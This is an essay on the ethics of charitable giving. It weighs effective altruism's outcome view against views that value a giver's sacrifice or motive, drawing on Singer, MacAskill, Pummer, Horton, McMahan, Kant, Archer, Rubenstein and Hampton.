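Berkey doubts that the comparison with stolen goods counts against giving where it does most good. If justice entitles everyone in the world to a decent minimum, then all of the global poor have a claim, and justice gives a donor no reason to favor some of them over others. That reply depends on a particular theory of justice. Without that theory, the first step holds for gifts meant to help people but not for gifts meant as repayment or thanks. Colvin's example of self-sacrifice, talking to the lonely bore, is a gift meant to help, because the point is presumably that he enjoys it.

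The second step is hard to deny when only one person stands to benefit, but more controversial when helping some people means not helping others. Ken Berger, then head of the charity rater Charity Navigator, and Robert Penna, a consultant, called the attempt to compare charities with different aims "moralistic" and "elitist". When MacAskill asked what they meant, they accepted his summary of their view, that nobody can weigh one person's interests against another's.

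MacAskill replied in the Stanford Social Innovation Review with the example of a burning building. A passer-by has time to save either a family of five or a painting worth $20,000, and saves the painting out of a passion for the arts. Almost everyone would think this a terrible choice, so they do weigh the interests of different people. Hospitals do the same when they treat heart attacks before coughs. MacAskill allowed that some comparisons may have no answer, such as whether to save one's spouse or one's child. His example refutes the claim that such comparisons are never possible. It is weaker support for ranking any two charities, because five lives so clearly matter more than one painting.

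Someone could accept that interests are comparable and still object that always helping the larger group is unfair. The patient at the expensive clinic values his sight as much as each of the other ten values theirs, yet he would have no chance of being cured. If the teacher tossed a coin, all eleven patients would have the same one-in-two chance, but she would cure an average of 5.5 people instead of ten. Akova thinks that effectiveness sometimes violates fairness, and looks for a method between always helping the greater number and always giving everyone an equal chance.

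The third step has exceptions in practice. Donors who visibly go without may persuade others to give, and Singer doubted that people who preach generosity without practising it would have much effect. A lonely man may be touched that his visitor gave up a Saturday to see him. On the outcome view, the good that these sacrifices do for others can count like any other good, but a sacrifice that does nobody any good earns no credit.

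Even if all three steps are true, they support the conclusion better as advice about where to give than as a judgment of a gift's moral worth. That judgment also requires the premise that a gift's worth depends only on how well it serves charity's purpose. People who hold the sacrifice view or the motive view reject this premise, but they can still give their own money to the cheaper clinic.

### Doing a lot of good at little cost

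Many philosophers think Singer's principles ask too much of people. In *Giving isn't demanding* (2018), MacAskill and the philosophers Andreas Mogensen and Toby Ord respond by asking for much less. They propose a "very weak principle of sacrifice", under which most middle-class people in rich countries ought to use at least 10% of their income to improve other people's lives effectively. According to Aloyo's *Effective altruism, tithing, and a principle of progressive giving* (2023), "middle-class" here means the top half of earners, except for people with unusually high living costs, such as those caused by a serious disability.

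The three philosophers hold that whether a duty is too demanding depends on how much well-being the person who has it would lose and on how much is at stake for others. They argue that giving 10% of one's income reduces the giver's well-being less, and does more good, than people expect. They estimate from comparisons between Americans with different incomes that a 10% lower income goes with a drop of about 0.1 on a ten-point scale of happiness.

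They see the small sacrifice involved as a strength of their argument. Someone who believes that morality can never demand much can easily reject Singer's strong principle, but has no obvious reason to refuse a request for something they will barely miss. Colvin treated the comfort of Singer's donors as a defect in their altruism. Her complaint is compatible with this argument, because a rescue that requires little sacrifice can be both harder to refuse and less admirable. Most people wouldn't praise a man for muddying his trousers to save a child, but they would be appalled if he refused.

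How little happiness donors lose by giving is disputed. Giving What We Can's *Can money buy happiness?* cites 2023 research by Matthew Killingsworth and Daniel Kahneman in which a doubling of income was associated with a rise in happiness of less than two points out of 100. If the same pattern holds for small changes, a 10% cut in income would be associated with a loss of about 0.3 points at most, even less than the chapter's estimate. But comparing people on different incomes does not show how giving money away affects a donor's happiness. Aloyo points out that losing a sum tends to feel worse than gaining it feels good, so a reluctant donor may be less happy than someone who never had the money.

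MacAskill had made a bolder case in an early blog post for the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics. *Giving isn't demanding* defended giving away half of one's wages. He wrote that someone on £40,000 who did so would fall only from the richest 1% of the world to the richest 2%. A reader replied that living on £20,000 instead of £40,000 makes an immense difference, whatever one's global ranking. MacAskill also cited an experiment in which people given a small sum were happier if they had to spend it on others. The reader doubted that this would apply to money people already had, and the later chapter acknowledges that the participants had no prior plans for the money.

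Aloyo's main objection is that even 10% is too much for some of the people the principle covers. He imagines a school secretary in New York who takes home $40,000 a year, or $3,333 a month. The median rent for a one-bedroom flat was about $2,700 a month in 2019, and infant childcare in the state cost about $15,000 a year. Those two bills would exceed his pay. Aloyo grants that the secretary could find a cheaper home, but few people would call giving 10% a very weak sacrifice even then. Aloyo concludes that the percentage should rise with income, which keeps the basic argument but changes who has to pay. MacAskill doesn't treat 10% as special either. Berg (2024) quotes him as saying that he doesn't think there is "a privileged stopping point, philosophically".

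A more radical objection, made in *Responsibility and the Demands of Morality* (2015), is that lost well-being is "a red herring", and that if utilitarianism is too demanding, it is because it makes people responsible for too much. On that view, someone could resent being answerable for every preventable death even if meeting that responsibility barely reduced their well-being. Evidence about happiness would not help answer this objection.

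### Expected and actual results

Suppose the teacher gives her $1,000 to the cheaper clinic, and a flood destroys the clinic before it performs any operations. Her money has cured nobody, but it would have cured one person at the other clinic. Judged by its actual result, her choice was worse.

She could not have known that, so it seems wrong to say that she chose badly. The expected result of a choice is the average of its possible results, weighted by how likely each one is. If her evidence suggested a one-in-ten chance that the cheaper clinic would close before treating anyone, the expected result of giving there was nine cures (0.9 × 10). The expected result of giving to the other clinic was at most one cure. Donors can use only expected results when they choose, because the actual results do not exist yet. They still care about actual results, which are also evidence for the next decision.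 If the clinic floods every other year, the teacher should change her estimate.

In the 1972 essay, Singer draws a related distinction between what people *reasonably believe* they ought to do and what they *really* ought to do. If everyone gave a great deal to Bengal at once, unaware of what others were giving, the relief funds would receive more than they could use, and some of the sacrifice would be unnecessary. Everyone would have done what they reasonably believed they ought to do, yet things would have gone better if they had all given a little less. Singer says this could not happen if everyone did what they really ought to do, which depends on the facts, including what other people are giving.

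Judging the teacher is different from judging her gift. If a man picked a charity at random, never looked into it, and happened to cure ten people, his gift would have achieved more than hers, but he would have been no more conscientious. Mill judged acts and people separately, but he thought that what someone does over the years is the strongest evidence of their character. One flooded clinic is almost no evidence of the teacher's character, but if she kept giving to projects that failed and never asked why, people could reasonably think less of her.

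### What a non-utilitarian can accept

One objection is that this argument is just utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. If so, anyone who rejects utilitarianism could ignore the argument.

The outcome view compares uses of resources that someone is giving away. It does not say how much they must give or that they may do anything at all to raise the money. Pummer explains in *Risky Giving* that many non-utilitarians believe in moral options, which allow people to keep both kidneys even if donating one would do more good, and moral constraints, which forbid stealing a kidney from one person to save another. Singer's principle is compatible with both, because he leaves it to his readers to decide which sacrifices are morally significant.

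Several non-utilitarian traditions also include strong duties to help. Immanuel Kant usually left people free to decide how and when to help, but Pummer's 2019 review of *The Ethics of Giving* mentions passages suggesting that he recognised a strict duty to help in emergencies. Singer quotes Thomas Aquinas, who held that the rich owe their surplus to the poor. Ord's *Global poverty and the demands of morality* (2014) also finds strong demands in parts of Christian ethics. But these views are mostly about how much people should help, and someone could share them without caring which charity does the most good.

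W. D. Ross, a British philosopher who rejected utilitarianism, comes closer to the outcome view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives*, Ross thought people had separate duties not to kill, lie or break promises, but had to do as much good as they could when none of these applied. Many non-utilitarians reject that last requirement. There is a separate dispute over whether even people who choose to give must give where it does the most good.

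Adding up results is a bigger problem for a non-utilitarian when a gift might harm someone. Pummer imagines 100 people with an illness that only 20% would survive. The only way to give them a drug is to put it in the water supply. Drug X would raise their chance of survival to 80%, even allowing for a side effect that kills some of them. Drug Y would raise it to 90%, but 100 healthy people drink the same water, and the drug would expose each of them to a 10% risk of death.

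Drug X saves 60 more lives on average. Drug Y saves 70 of the ill and kills ten of the healthy, for the same net gain. If only total lives mattered, the two drugs would be equally good. Many non-utilitarians would find drug Y much harder to justify, because the healthy people bear a risk for someone else's benefit. Pummer does not think this rules out giving to charity. He thinks distributing bed nets against malaria mostly resembles drug X, because the people exposed to any risk are also likely to benefit. But a donor who shares his concern has to consider whom a programme might harm as well as how much good it does in total.

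The impartiality premise also matters when the donor has a tie to one of the people who need help. If the one patient at the expensive clinic is the teacher's brother, the impartial outcome view still favours the ten strangers. Many non-utilitarians would think she may pay for her brother's operation, and some would think less of her if she didn't. Singer's argument about distance does not settle this, because a neighbour's child and a child in Bengal are both other people's children. He addresses the question in his postscript, where he accepts that it is usually better for people to take primary responsibility for their own lives, but considers this a secondary rule that gives way when people are starving.

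Brandon Boesch, another contributor to *The Ethics of Giving*, thinks a committed citizen of a town should at least seriously consider giving part of her charity budget to causes there, since acting for a community is part of belonging to it. Berkey replies that people should develop commitments consistent with everyone mattering equally. Boesch and Berkey have nothing to disagree about when the teacher has no tie to anyone at either clinic, but they would disagree about a gift to the hospice that nursed her mother.

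## Whether someone who gives must give where it does most good

Many people who reject Singer's strong principle believe that large sacrifices for strangers are optional. On this view, a bus driver who has saved $5,000 to replace his failing car may keep the money, although it would do more good at an eye clinic. Suppose he gives it away after all and has a choice of two clinics. One would use it to cure five people of blindness, and the other would cure fifty. He picks the first, for no particular reason. He would have done nothing wrong by keeping the money, so it seems strange to say that he does wrong by curing five people.

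In *Whether and Where to Give* (2016), Theron Pummer, a philosopher at the University of St Andrews, argues against the assumption that if it is up to people whether to give, it is also up to them where. He had raised this assumption with at least three hundred people, and he estimates that about half found it plausible. Pummer thinks the driver has a conditional obligation, a duty that applies only if someone chooses to do something optional. In his view, the driver need not give, but if he does, he must cure the fifty.

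### The all or nothing problem

The philosopher Joe Horton showed in 2017 that this position leads to a puzzle. In the case that gave his paper its title, "The All or Nothing Problem", a building is about to collapse on two children. A passer-by can do nothing, save one child by letting the building crush her arms, or save both children by letting it crush her arms. The puzzle, as Pummer's *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (2019) sets it out, runs as follows:

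1. The passer-by may save neither child, because losing both arms is such a large sacrifice.
2. It is wrong for her to save only one, because saving both would cost her no more.
3. If one act is permissible and another is wrong, a person ought to do the permissible one rather than the wrong one.
4. So she ought to save neither child rather than save only one.

For people who are unwilling to do the most good, this conclusion turns an argument for giving more effectively into an argument for not giving. If the passer-by dislikes one of the children and is willing to save only the other, the conclusion implies that she should let both die. By the same reasoning, a driver who refuses to cure the fifty should buy his car and leave all fifty-five people blind.

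Anyone who wants to avoid this has to reject one of the first three steps. People who think the driver may give wherever he likes would reject the second.

Pummer defends the second step with a case of his own. One stranger is stuck on a railway track and a hundred on another, twenty feet away, with a runaway train heading down each. A bystander can stop either train by putting her arm in its way, but she cannot reach both in time. Pummer thinks she may keep her arm or give it up to save the hundred, but that it would be wrong to give it up to save the one. She loses the arm whichever train she stops, so the loss explains why she might stand back but not why she would let 99 more people die. Gordon-Solmon (2020) makes the same point about Horton's passer-by. Her arms are the only interest that excuses her from a rescue, so once she gives them up, she has to save both children.

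Pummer answers the objection that the money belongs to the driver by imagining a person who enjoys helping so much that giving away $1,000 to save a life would leave her no worse off overall. It still seems wrong for her to refuse, even though the money is hers. If ownership doesn't excuse her from helping when she would be no worse off, it is hard to see why it would excuse the driver from helping far more people at no further sacrifice.

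A more practical worry is that donors who accept Pummer's view will stop giving, because that is the cheapest way to avoid doing wrong. He answers that bad effects would not make the view false, and that the effects might be good anyway. In the example of the two clinics, each donor who switches to the cheaper one adds 45 cures, and each who stops giving loses five. The total number of cures would fall only if more than nine donors quit for every one who switched.

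### Two ways out

Horton rejects the first step, that it is permissible to save neither child, for anyone willing to make the sacrifice. A passer-by who is unwilling to lose her arms to save either child may walk away. But if she is willing to lose them to save one, she cannot cite her arms as a reason to leave the other, so she ought to save both. If she isn't going to save both, she ought to save one, which is the next best option.

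Horton's account gives sensible advice, but Pummer finds two difficulties in it. Everyone who makes a sacrifice was willing to make it, so on Horton's account nobody who makes one goes beyond duty. Horton also seems to ask more of generous people than of selfish ones, since someone who is ready to give up her arms but keeps them has done wrong, while someone who would never have considered it has not.

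Pummer instead rejects the third step, though it works well in ordinary cases. For example, someone who isn't going to say anything nice should say nothing, because saying nothing is permissible and saying something nasty is wrong. But Pummer also imagines a man who can press one button to save a hundred children, or a different one to save the same hundred and also another child's foot. Either button drops him into a pit of red-hot coals, so he is permitted to press neither. Pressing the first seems wrong, because it needlessly lets a child lose a foot. The third step would then require a man who isn't going to save the foot to let the hundred children die, which is absurd.

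Pummer thinks the passer-by ought to save both children or neither, but may save one if she isn't going to save both. This permission is conditional, so it does not make saving one permissible outright. Philosophers similarly say that someone who is going to commit a murder ought at least to do it gently, which does not make gentle murder acceptable.

| | Keep the $5,000 | Cure five | Cure fifty |
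|---|---|---|---|
| The common assumption | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |
| Horton, if the driver is unwilling to give | Permissible | Wrong | Permissible |
| Horton, if the driver is willing to give | Wrong | Wrong, but better than keeping it | Required |
| Pummer | Permissible | Wrong, but permissible if he isn't going to cure fifty | Permissible |

Pummer later argued in *The Rules of Rescue* (2023) that a wrong act of this kind can be praiseworthy. He can therefore admire the driver for curing five people while holding that the driver should have cured fifty. This makes the view much easier to accept, but it also makes "wrong" a milder criticism than usual.

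### Choosing before paying

Jeff McMahan, an Oxford philosopher who calls himself an advocate of effective altruism, doubts that the argument applies to ordinary donors. In *Doing Good and Doing the Best*, McMahan (2018) considers Leona Helmsley, a businesswoman who left billions of dollars to a charitable trust with the care of dogs as its first purpose. He thinks that most of the fortune was not morally hers to dispose of. But since she could have burned the part that was hers, he asks whether it could be wrong to spend that part on dogs when it could have saved people.

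McMahan starts from a case by the philosopher Shelly Kagan. A rescuer runs into a burning building and finds a child and a caged bird, but she can carry only one, and she takes the bird. McMahan agrees that this is wrong, because she has already taken the risk that would have excused her from helping, and saving the child would now require almost no further sacrifice.

He then moves the child and the bird to different parts of the building, near separate entrances. The rescuer has to choose an entrance before she runs any risk, and if she goes in for the bird, she can no longer reach the child. She therefore never has a chance to save the child without taking on further risk. Donors are in the same position, since they choose a charity before they part with their money. So whatever makes it wrong to save the bird in Kagan's case does not make it wrong to give to the less effective charity.

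The order of events is a real difference, but it probably doesn't matter so much. Pummer's bystander also chooses a track before she loses her arm, and most people who think it wrong for her to save the one person will not change their minds when they notice this. McMahan himself finds it counterintuitive that the rescuer may use the bird's door. He also concedes, in a passage added to the proofs of his chapter, that his reasoning seems to imply that a rescuer may use a method that harms someone even when a harmless one would work as well and require no greater sacrifice from her.

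His explanation does apply to some donors. People who use a donor-advised fund, an account for charitable gifts, give up their money permanently when they pay it in and recommend charities later. They are like someone already inside the building, because recommending a better charity would cost them no more money. McMahan wondered whether charities could arrange giving in this order, but doubted that they could permissibly lead donors into it without their knowledge. Donors who use these funds, however, have chosen the arrangement themselves, often for tax reasons.

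The clinics also differ from Horton's case because the fifty patients do not include the five. If the driver switches, five people who would have seen stay blind. McMahan concludes that this difference does not matter in itself. He thinks that someone who has already made the sacrifice a rescue requires should save both of one stranger's arms rather than one of another stranger's. Pummer agrees that it is wrong to give up one's arms for one child rather than for five others, but admits that this is less obvious than in the original case.

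### When the better gift is harder to make

The driver had no preference between the clinics, but Helmsley preferred to help dogs because she cared about them and apparently disliked most people. Leaving the money to people would have meant giving up both the money and the result she wanted. McMahan argues that if giving up the money was enough to make giving optional, a gift that also required giving up that result can hardly be a duty.

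Pummer answers by changing the train case so that the bystander would lose her arm and get a mild sore throat if she saved the hundred. It still seems wrong to save the one. A small extra sacrifice therefore isn't an excuse for doing less good when the difference in good is large. Pummer thinks Helmsley-like donors would be wrong to favour dogs if helping people were only slightly harder for them.

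Pummer doesn't set an exact limit on how much more donors must sacrifice to do more good. His weakest principle forbids a much worse act only when the better one requires no greater sacrifice from the agent. Stronger versions forbid it even when the better act requires a slightly, moderately or much greater sacrifice, and he finds them less plausible as they get stronger. He is inclined to accept the moderate version when donors would lose only some progress on their own projects, but is less sure when they would lose well-being. People who are very badly off, or who have already sacrificed a great deal for others, may not have to sacrifice any more.

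Suppose the driver's mother died of a rare cancer, and he would feel he had let her down if he gave the money to anything but research on that cancer. Pummer can accept that as an excuse if the loss to him is large enough. But the excuse may cover only part of the $5,000, since most donors can split their gifts. It also would not let him pick a badly run cancer charity over a good one, because love for his mother gives him no reason to prefer the charity that wastes his money.

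Comparing charities within one cause is enough to support Pummer's claim that conditional obligations are common. But Berkey, in *Effectiveness and Demandingness* (2020), argues that they apply to only a narrow range of gifts. If so, effective altruists cannot use them to avoid arguing about how much people must give, and have to defend fairly demanding duties to give in the first place. McMahan suggests a similar strategy at the end of his chapter. The disagreement is partly about facts neither side has measured, such as how often donors have a favourite charity and how much they would mind switching.

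Later work citing Horton's paper has continued the argument. In a 2023 Cambridge thesis, Emma Curran rejects both his and Pummer's arguments for the conditional obligation. In a 2024 article, Christian Barry and Seth Lazar examine a principle they call Symmetry. Suppose that someone would be morally required to put up with a week of guilt to cure one stranger, if nothing else were at stake. Under Symmetry, a donor who has already done more than duty requires must still put up with another week of guilt to cure one more. By that test, the driver would need a strong attachment to justify leaving 45 more people blind.

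### From rescues to donations

Thomas Sinclair, also at Oxford, objects to the argument's starting point without appealing to attachments. In *Are we conditionally obligated to be effective altruists?*, Sinclair (2018) argues that Horton and Pummer treat doing the most good as the default and then excuse people when it demands too much of them. Someone who rejects utilitarianism more thoroughly would start from what people owe each other. If the driver owes nothing to any of the patients, he needs no excuse for helping five rather than fifty.

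Horton and Pummer (2017), in *Effective altruism for everyone*, offer a principle meant to suit such people. Under this principle, people have a claim to aid if they are badly enough off and someone can help them enough, and it is wrong to meet weaker claims when meeting stronger ones would cost the same. Blind patients probably have such claims, while visitors to an art gallery probably don't. Sinclair doubts that individuals owe strangers as much as the principle requires. He thinks that even if they do, it covers much less than all charitable giving and may not always favour the larger group.

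In *The Rules of Rescue*, Pummer makes the bolder claim that many people must spend at least 10% of their time and money helping others, and that those who do only this minimum must do it in the most cost-effective way. He argues for this by changing one detail of an imagined rescue at a time. In one example, a hiker can pay by phone to move a bulldozer into the path of a boulder and save a stranger. The hiker seems to have the same duty to pay whether the stranger is ten feet or a thousand miles away.

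Sinclair, in *Effective Altruism and Requiring Reasons to Help Others* (2024), thinks these examples include something that donations usually lack. The hiker knows that a particular person is about to die, and ignoring that would show contempt for the person's life. Sinclair contrasts the hiker with a cyclist who rides past a school without noticing that a five-year-old has slipped through a faulty gate and is about to fall into a river. The cyclist had warned the authorities for years that this would happen, but does not wrong the child in the way the hiker would wrong the stranger. Sinclair thinks donors who know about global poverty only in general terms are like the cyclist.

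That comparison fits people who rarely think about charity better than it fits the driver, who has both clinics' figures in front of him. He hasn't met the patients, but he can hardly say he didn't notice them. Sinclair also leaves open that failing to give may be wrong in some other way.

In a 2024 review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Violetta Igneski points out that Pummer's rules imply that someone with $6,000 should walk past a drowning child whose rescue would cost all of it, if giving the money to a malaria charity would save two people. Igneski disagrees with this conclusion and expects many readers to do the same. Pummer can explain why he thinks they are mistaken, but his method relies on people's judgments about cases, and many of those judgments conflict with his conclusion here.

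A single clear case can refute a general rule. If it is wrong to give up an arm for one person rather than a hundred, then freedom to refuse to help does not always include freedom to choose whom to help. But the bystander in that case knows exactly what each choice will do, while the driver has to rely on estimates. If the driver had never heard of the cheaper clinic, he would not have refused to support it. The argument against him is strong only if he knows of a much better charity, could support it about as easily, and still picks the other one.

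### Why the definition leaves this out too

MacAskill considered adding a conditional obligation to his definition of effective altruism: anyone who gives must give where it does most good. He left it out for reasons similar to his reasons for leaving out sacrifice, including his wish to accommodate different moral views, though he thought the case for leaving it out was weaker. He thought it reasonable to hold, for example, that people who are permitted to give nothing are also permitted to aim to do less good than they could.

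MacAskill also saw that any such rule would need exceptions that people would dispute, such as for donors whose integrity would suffer if they gave where it did most good, or for people who have already given away most of what they have and want to spend a little on a less effective charity they love. He could have avoided these disputes by saying only that people have *some* reason to do as much good as possible, but he thought that claim too weak to be interesting. Under his definition, a driver who knowingly cures five people instead of fifty is not practising effective altruism with that $5,000. MacAskill leaves it to moral philosophers to debate whether the driver has done anything wrong.

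## The argument that sacrifice and motive matter in themselves

In the gospels of Mark (12:41–44) and Luke (21:1–4), Jesus watches people put money into the temple treasury in Jerusalem. Rich men put in large sums. A poor widow puts in two small copper coins, or mites, worth about a sixty-fourth of a labourer's daily wage. Jesus says that she has given more than all the others, because they gave out of their abundance and she gave everything she had to live on.

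The temple didn't gain more from the widow than from the rich men, so Jesus was measuring the gift by what the giver had left. By that measure, the care worker who goes without a car gives more than the investor who keeps $2,970,000. Jesus doesn't mention why the widow gave, so the story supports the sacrifice view more directly than the motive view. He also doesn't say what her coins would pay for, or whether she should have kept one for food. In Mark's version, he has just condemned scribes who "devour widows' houses", and he goes on to predict the temple's destruction. The biblical scholar Addison Wright argued in 1982 that Jesus was lamenting the gift rather than recommending it. Even on the traditional reading, someone could agree that she gave more than the rich men and still wish she had given her coins to another widow instead of the temple.

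Philosophers have offered several reasons for thinking that what a giver gives up, or why they give, matters whatever the money does.

### Kant's philanthropist

Immanuel Kant thought the moral worth of an act depends on the will behind it. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he describes a man who has always enjoyed helping people, until grief destroys his feeling for anyone else's troubles. The man still helps, but only because he thinks it his duty. Kant says his help now has genuine moral worth for the first time, whereas his earlier kindness was right and deserved encouragement, but not esteem. By this standard, a restaurant owner who gives to be in the local paper earns no moral credit. Kant also thought that a good will that achieved nothing, through sheer bad luck, would still shine "like a jewel", so a teacher whose eye clinic floods before it treats anyone loses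 no credit.

This argument supports the value of sacrifice less than it seems to. On a common reading of Kant, the man's grief matters because it removes every other motive and so makes it clear that he acts from duty, but it adds nothing to the worth of what he does.

The best reply is that the people who receive help can care why it was given. In 1976 the philosopher Michael Stocker imagined a hospital patient who is delighted by a friend's visit until he learns that the friend came purely out of duty. Colvin's lonely bore might feel the same about his visitor. In *Moral Saints* (1982), the philosopher Susan Wolf distinguishes a Rational Saint, who gives up his own happiness because morality matters more, from a Loving Saint, whose happiness lies in making others happy. She calls reverence for morality a noble motive, but hardly the one she hopes to find behind a father's help for his son.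 This objection is weaker when the giver and the recipient are strangers, since a patient at an eye clinic doesn't usually need the donor's affection.

Kant's view also gives no excuse for careless giving. He thought a person with a good will uses every means in their power to achieve an end, rather than merely wishing for it. A donor who wants blind people to see but never asks whether the clinic operates on anyone does not have a good will in that sense.

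### What a sacrifice shows

Anyone can say they care about strangers, but someone who goes without a car to help them has given some proof of it. The rich men at the temple may have cared as much as the widow did, but their gifts couldn't show it.

If a sacrifice matters only as a sign of concern, though, it stops mattering once people can see the concern in some other way. The retired teacher lost nothing once her sister offered to pay for her holiday, but few people would think less of her for that. They would admire her for what she was willing to lose, which is closer to the motive view than to the sacrifice view.

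A defender of sacrifice could answer that caring about someone partly consists in making sacrifices for them. A man who says he would do anything for his brother, but finds an excuse each time his brother needs him, doesn't care much about his brother. But this example shows only that caring involves being ready to give things up. A man whose brother never needed anything might care just as much as one who had made sacrifices.

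The size of a loss is a poor measure of concern, because concern makes losses smaller. Varden (2021), in *Review of Sidney Axinn's Sacrifice and Value*, doubts that generosity always feels like a loss, citing the example of making tea for one's wife with joy and affection. A husband who resents making the tea sacrifices more than one who enjoys it, and presumably loves his wife less. The loss also depends on how much someone values what they give up. Wolf wonders how little a Loving Saint must love his stereo or his hot fudge sundae if he gives it up cheerfully. So a sacrifice is good evidence of concern only when people are about equally attached to what they are losing.

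People can also make great sacrifices for causes that don't deserve them. First Things' *Self-transcendence and sacrifice* takes an extreme example from the philosopher Moshe Halbertal, who quotes Heinrich Himmler describing the murder of the Jews as a frightening task that called on Nazis to become "superhumanly inhuman". Varden thinks that even in a good cause, a sacrifice is an error and creates no value if it fails to help the people it is meant for.

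### Going beyond duty

In November 2015, shortly after a suicide bomber blew himself up outside a mosque in Beirut, Adel Termos saw a second bomber heading for a crowd. Termos tackled him and died when the bomb went off, but he saved many other people. His act was supererogatory, meaning that it was good but more than duty required. Such acts raise the question of why helping is optional if it is so good, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with the Good Samaritan.

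Many philosophers answer that it is optional because it involves a sacrifice. Alfred Archer (2016), in *Supererogation, Sacrifice and The Limits of Duty*, rejects this answer, but first builds the best argument he can for it:

1. If someone can do something morally better at no extra cost to themselves, it is wrong to do the worse thing.
2. So an act that is better than the minimum duty requires can be optional only if it costs the person more than doing the minimum.
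3. Supererogatory acts are optional and better than the minimum.
4. So every supererogatory act involves a sacrifice.

Archer calls the first step the No Cost Principle. He takes it from the philosopher Dale Dorsey, who thinks giving half one's salary to Oxfam is a duty if it hardly affects one's well-being, but goes beyond duty if it seriously reduces it. By that test, the investor, who won't notice his loss, has only done his duty, while the care worker may have gone beyond hers. This argument is probably the strongest version of Colvin's complaint about Singer's comfortable donors.

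Archer's counterexample is a real Londoner, known as the Free Help Guy, who offers free help over the internet. He has helped one man find his estranged father and several people find jobs, and says he has got more out of it than anyone else. Archer compares him with an imaginary No Help Nigel, who finds helping people duller than daytime television. Suppose each man could spend a free afternoon helping someone or watching television. Under the No Cost Principle, Guy must help, because he would enjoy it more, but Nigel may watch television. Archer thinks it unfair that a better developed conscience should bring heavier duties. The principle would also mean that a saint who always enjoyed helping could never go beyond duty.

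Archer points out that, under this principle, a weak-willed person who gets a warm glow from helping but seldom helps would have heavier duties than Wolf's Rational Saint, who helps constantly and enjoys none of it. So the principle doesn't single out better people for heavier duties, even if one could accept a principle that did.

Archer's own explanation is that people need room to choose and pursue their own projects. Guy could permissibly have spent his afternoons writing a novel or collecting stamps, even if he would have enjoyed that less.

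This seems to conflict with Pummer's judgment about a woman who enjoys helping so much that she would lose nothing by paying to save a life. Pummer thinks she would be wrong to refuse. Both judgments are plausible, and Archer can accept both, because a single life-saving gift would leave the woman plenty of room for her own projects, while a duty to spend every free afternoon helping would leave Guy very little.

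Even if the No Cost Principle were true, Termos's sacrifice would only be a reason why nobody could have demanded that he tackle the bomber. Tackling him was good because it saved people, and it would have been better still if Termos had survived. Someone could reply that people deserve credit for exceeding their duty, so sacrifice earns credit indirectly. But if Archer is right, the Free Help Guy also exceeds his duty, so he deserves credit for the afternoons he spent helping people, even though he enjoyed them.

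### The librarian's million

Carol Sue Snowden worked for thirty years as a librarian in Columbus, Ohio. She lived frugally and spent her money mostly on books. When she died, she left over $1 million to the Columbus Metropolitan Library and seven local schools. In *The Lessons of Effective Altruism*, the political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein (2016) uses her as an example of someone most people would admire but effective altruists would consider mistaken about where to give.

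Snowden may not have sacrificed much. She could not have spent the money after her death, and if she wanted little besides books, living frugally was no great loss either. Her gift is appealing because it fits her life so well. On this view, a gift can be valuable because it expresses a commitment or a relationship. Rubenstein gives the smaller example of sponsoring her niece's school dance-a-thon for the American Cancer Society. In large part, she is showing her niece that she loves her.

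Rubenstein does not defend Snowden's choice, however, and she thinks effective altruists have shown that their way of giving is better than following a passion. She cites MacAskill's comparison, in which $50,000 either trains one guide dog in the United States or pays for surgery to prevent blindness from trachoma, an eye infection, for 500 people in a poor country. Some researchers doubt such comparisons, but at that price Snowden's money could have protected the sight of 10,000 people. Rubenstein imagines a young adult who is going blind asking a donor why the money went to a guide dog instead. She writes that there may be a good answer, but that donors should face the question.

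Rubenstein suggests that effective altruists can count the money for the dance-a-thon as personal spending rather than as part of what they give to do good. That works for a small sponsorship but not for Snowden, because the million dollars was the money she had available to give.

A more promising reply is that Snowden could have expressed her love of the library with a smaller gift. Half a million dollars would have shown it about as well and left the other half million for eye surgery. The number of operations grows with the amount given, while the gratitude a gift expresses grows much more slowly, if at all. But Snowden may have wanted to help readers in Columbus as well as show what they meant to her, and the second half million would have bought them more books.

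In *Effectiveness and Ecumenicity*, the philosopher Chong-Ming Lim offers another defence of such donors. Effective altruists say their movement is open to people with many different moral views, so they can't simply assume that well-being is the only thing worth promoting. Someone who pays for guide dogs may want a fairer society that includes disabled people. Lim thinks effective altruists should say only that preventing trachoma does more *for well-being*, and the donor could agree with that and still pay for guide dogs.

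MacAskill's definition leaves less room for this reply, because he tentatively takes the good to be well-being. Lim's defence also keeps much of the outcome view. If Snowden gave to spread knowledge, someone could still ask whether another library would have spread more of it with the same money, and only the argument from commitment explains why it had to be *her* library.

Rubenstein worries most about the attitude people bring to giving. She thinks effective altruists' stories about rescuing people from burning buildings encourage donors to see themselves as heroes and the poor as helpless victims whom they needn't listen to. That would be a fault in how donors relate to the people they help, even if their money did just as much good. She offers no evidence of how many effective altruists think this way.

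### Too much selflessness

Some philosophers' objections to prizing sacrifice have nothing to do with results. In *Selflessness and the Loss of Self*, Jean Hampton (1993) describes an acquaintance she calls Terry, who was pregnant with twins while raising two young sons. Terry's husband worked long hours at a law firm, and she did most of the childcare and housework. By the end of the third month she looked exhausted. One twin died in the fourth month, and the other was born three months early with serious medical problems. Hampton blamed the husband for not helping. A week later a friend told Hampton she was wrong, because Terry's marriage was good and women like Terry accepted that most of this work was theirs.

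Hampton's essay questions whether such selflessness is a virtue. Matravers's review of her collected essays, *The Intrinsic Worth of Persons*, explains that she considered self-development morally required, so a sacrifice that leaves no room for it is wrong. People who respect themselves properly know that they are worth as much as anyone else. They also know what human beings need in general, and what they need to flourish as the particular people they are.

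Hampton agreed with Kant that morality sometimes requires people to serve others against their own interests, but she thought such service commendable only if it also fits the person's conception of themselves. She wanted to distinguish people who freely choose to care for others from people whom others exploit, though she admitted that this is harder in practice than in theory. She also blamed societies that keep forcing people of one sex, class or race to choose between their own development and the people they love. Someone who agreed with Hampton would want to know whether the widow thought her own needs mattered before praising her.

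Hampton's argument counts against the idea that a bigger sacrifice is always better. It hardly applies to the care worker, who loses a car but can keep her friends, her health and most of her plans.

Wolf goes further and says she is glad that neither she nor the people she cares about most are moral saints, meaning people whose every action is as morally good as possible. Someone who spends all their time healing the sick or raising money for Oxfam has no time to read Victorian novels, play the oboe or improve their backhand. None of these is essential to a good life, but a life with nothing of the kind seems to her "strangely barren". She accepts that Mother Teresa was a morally better person than Katharine Hepburn, but thinks it is as reasonable, and as good, to take Hepburn as a role model.

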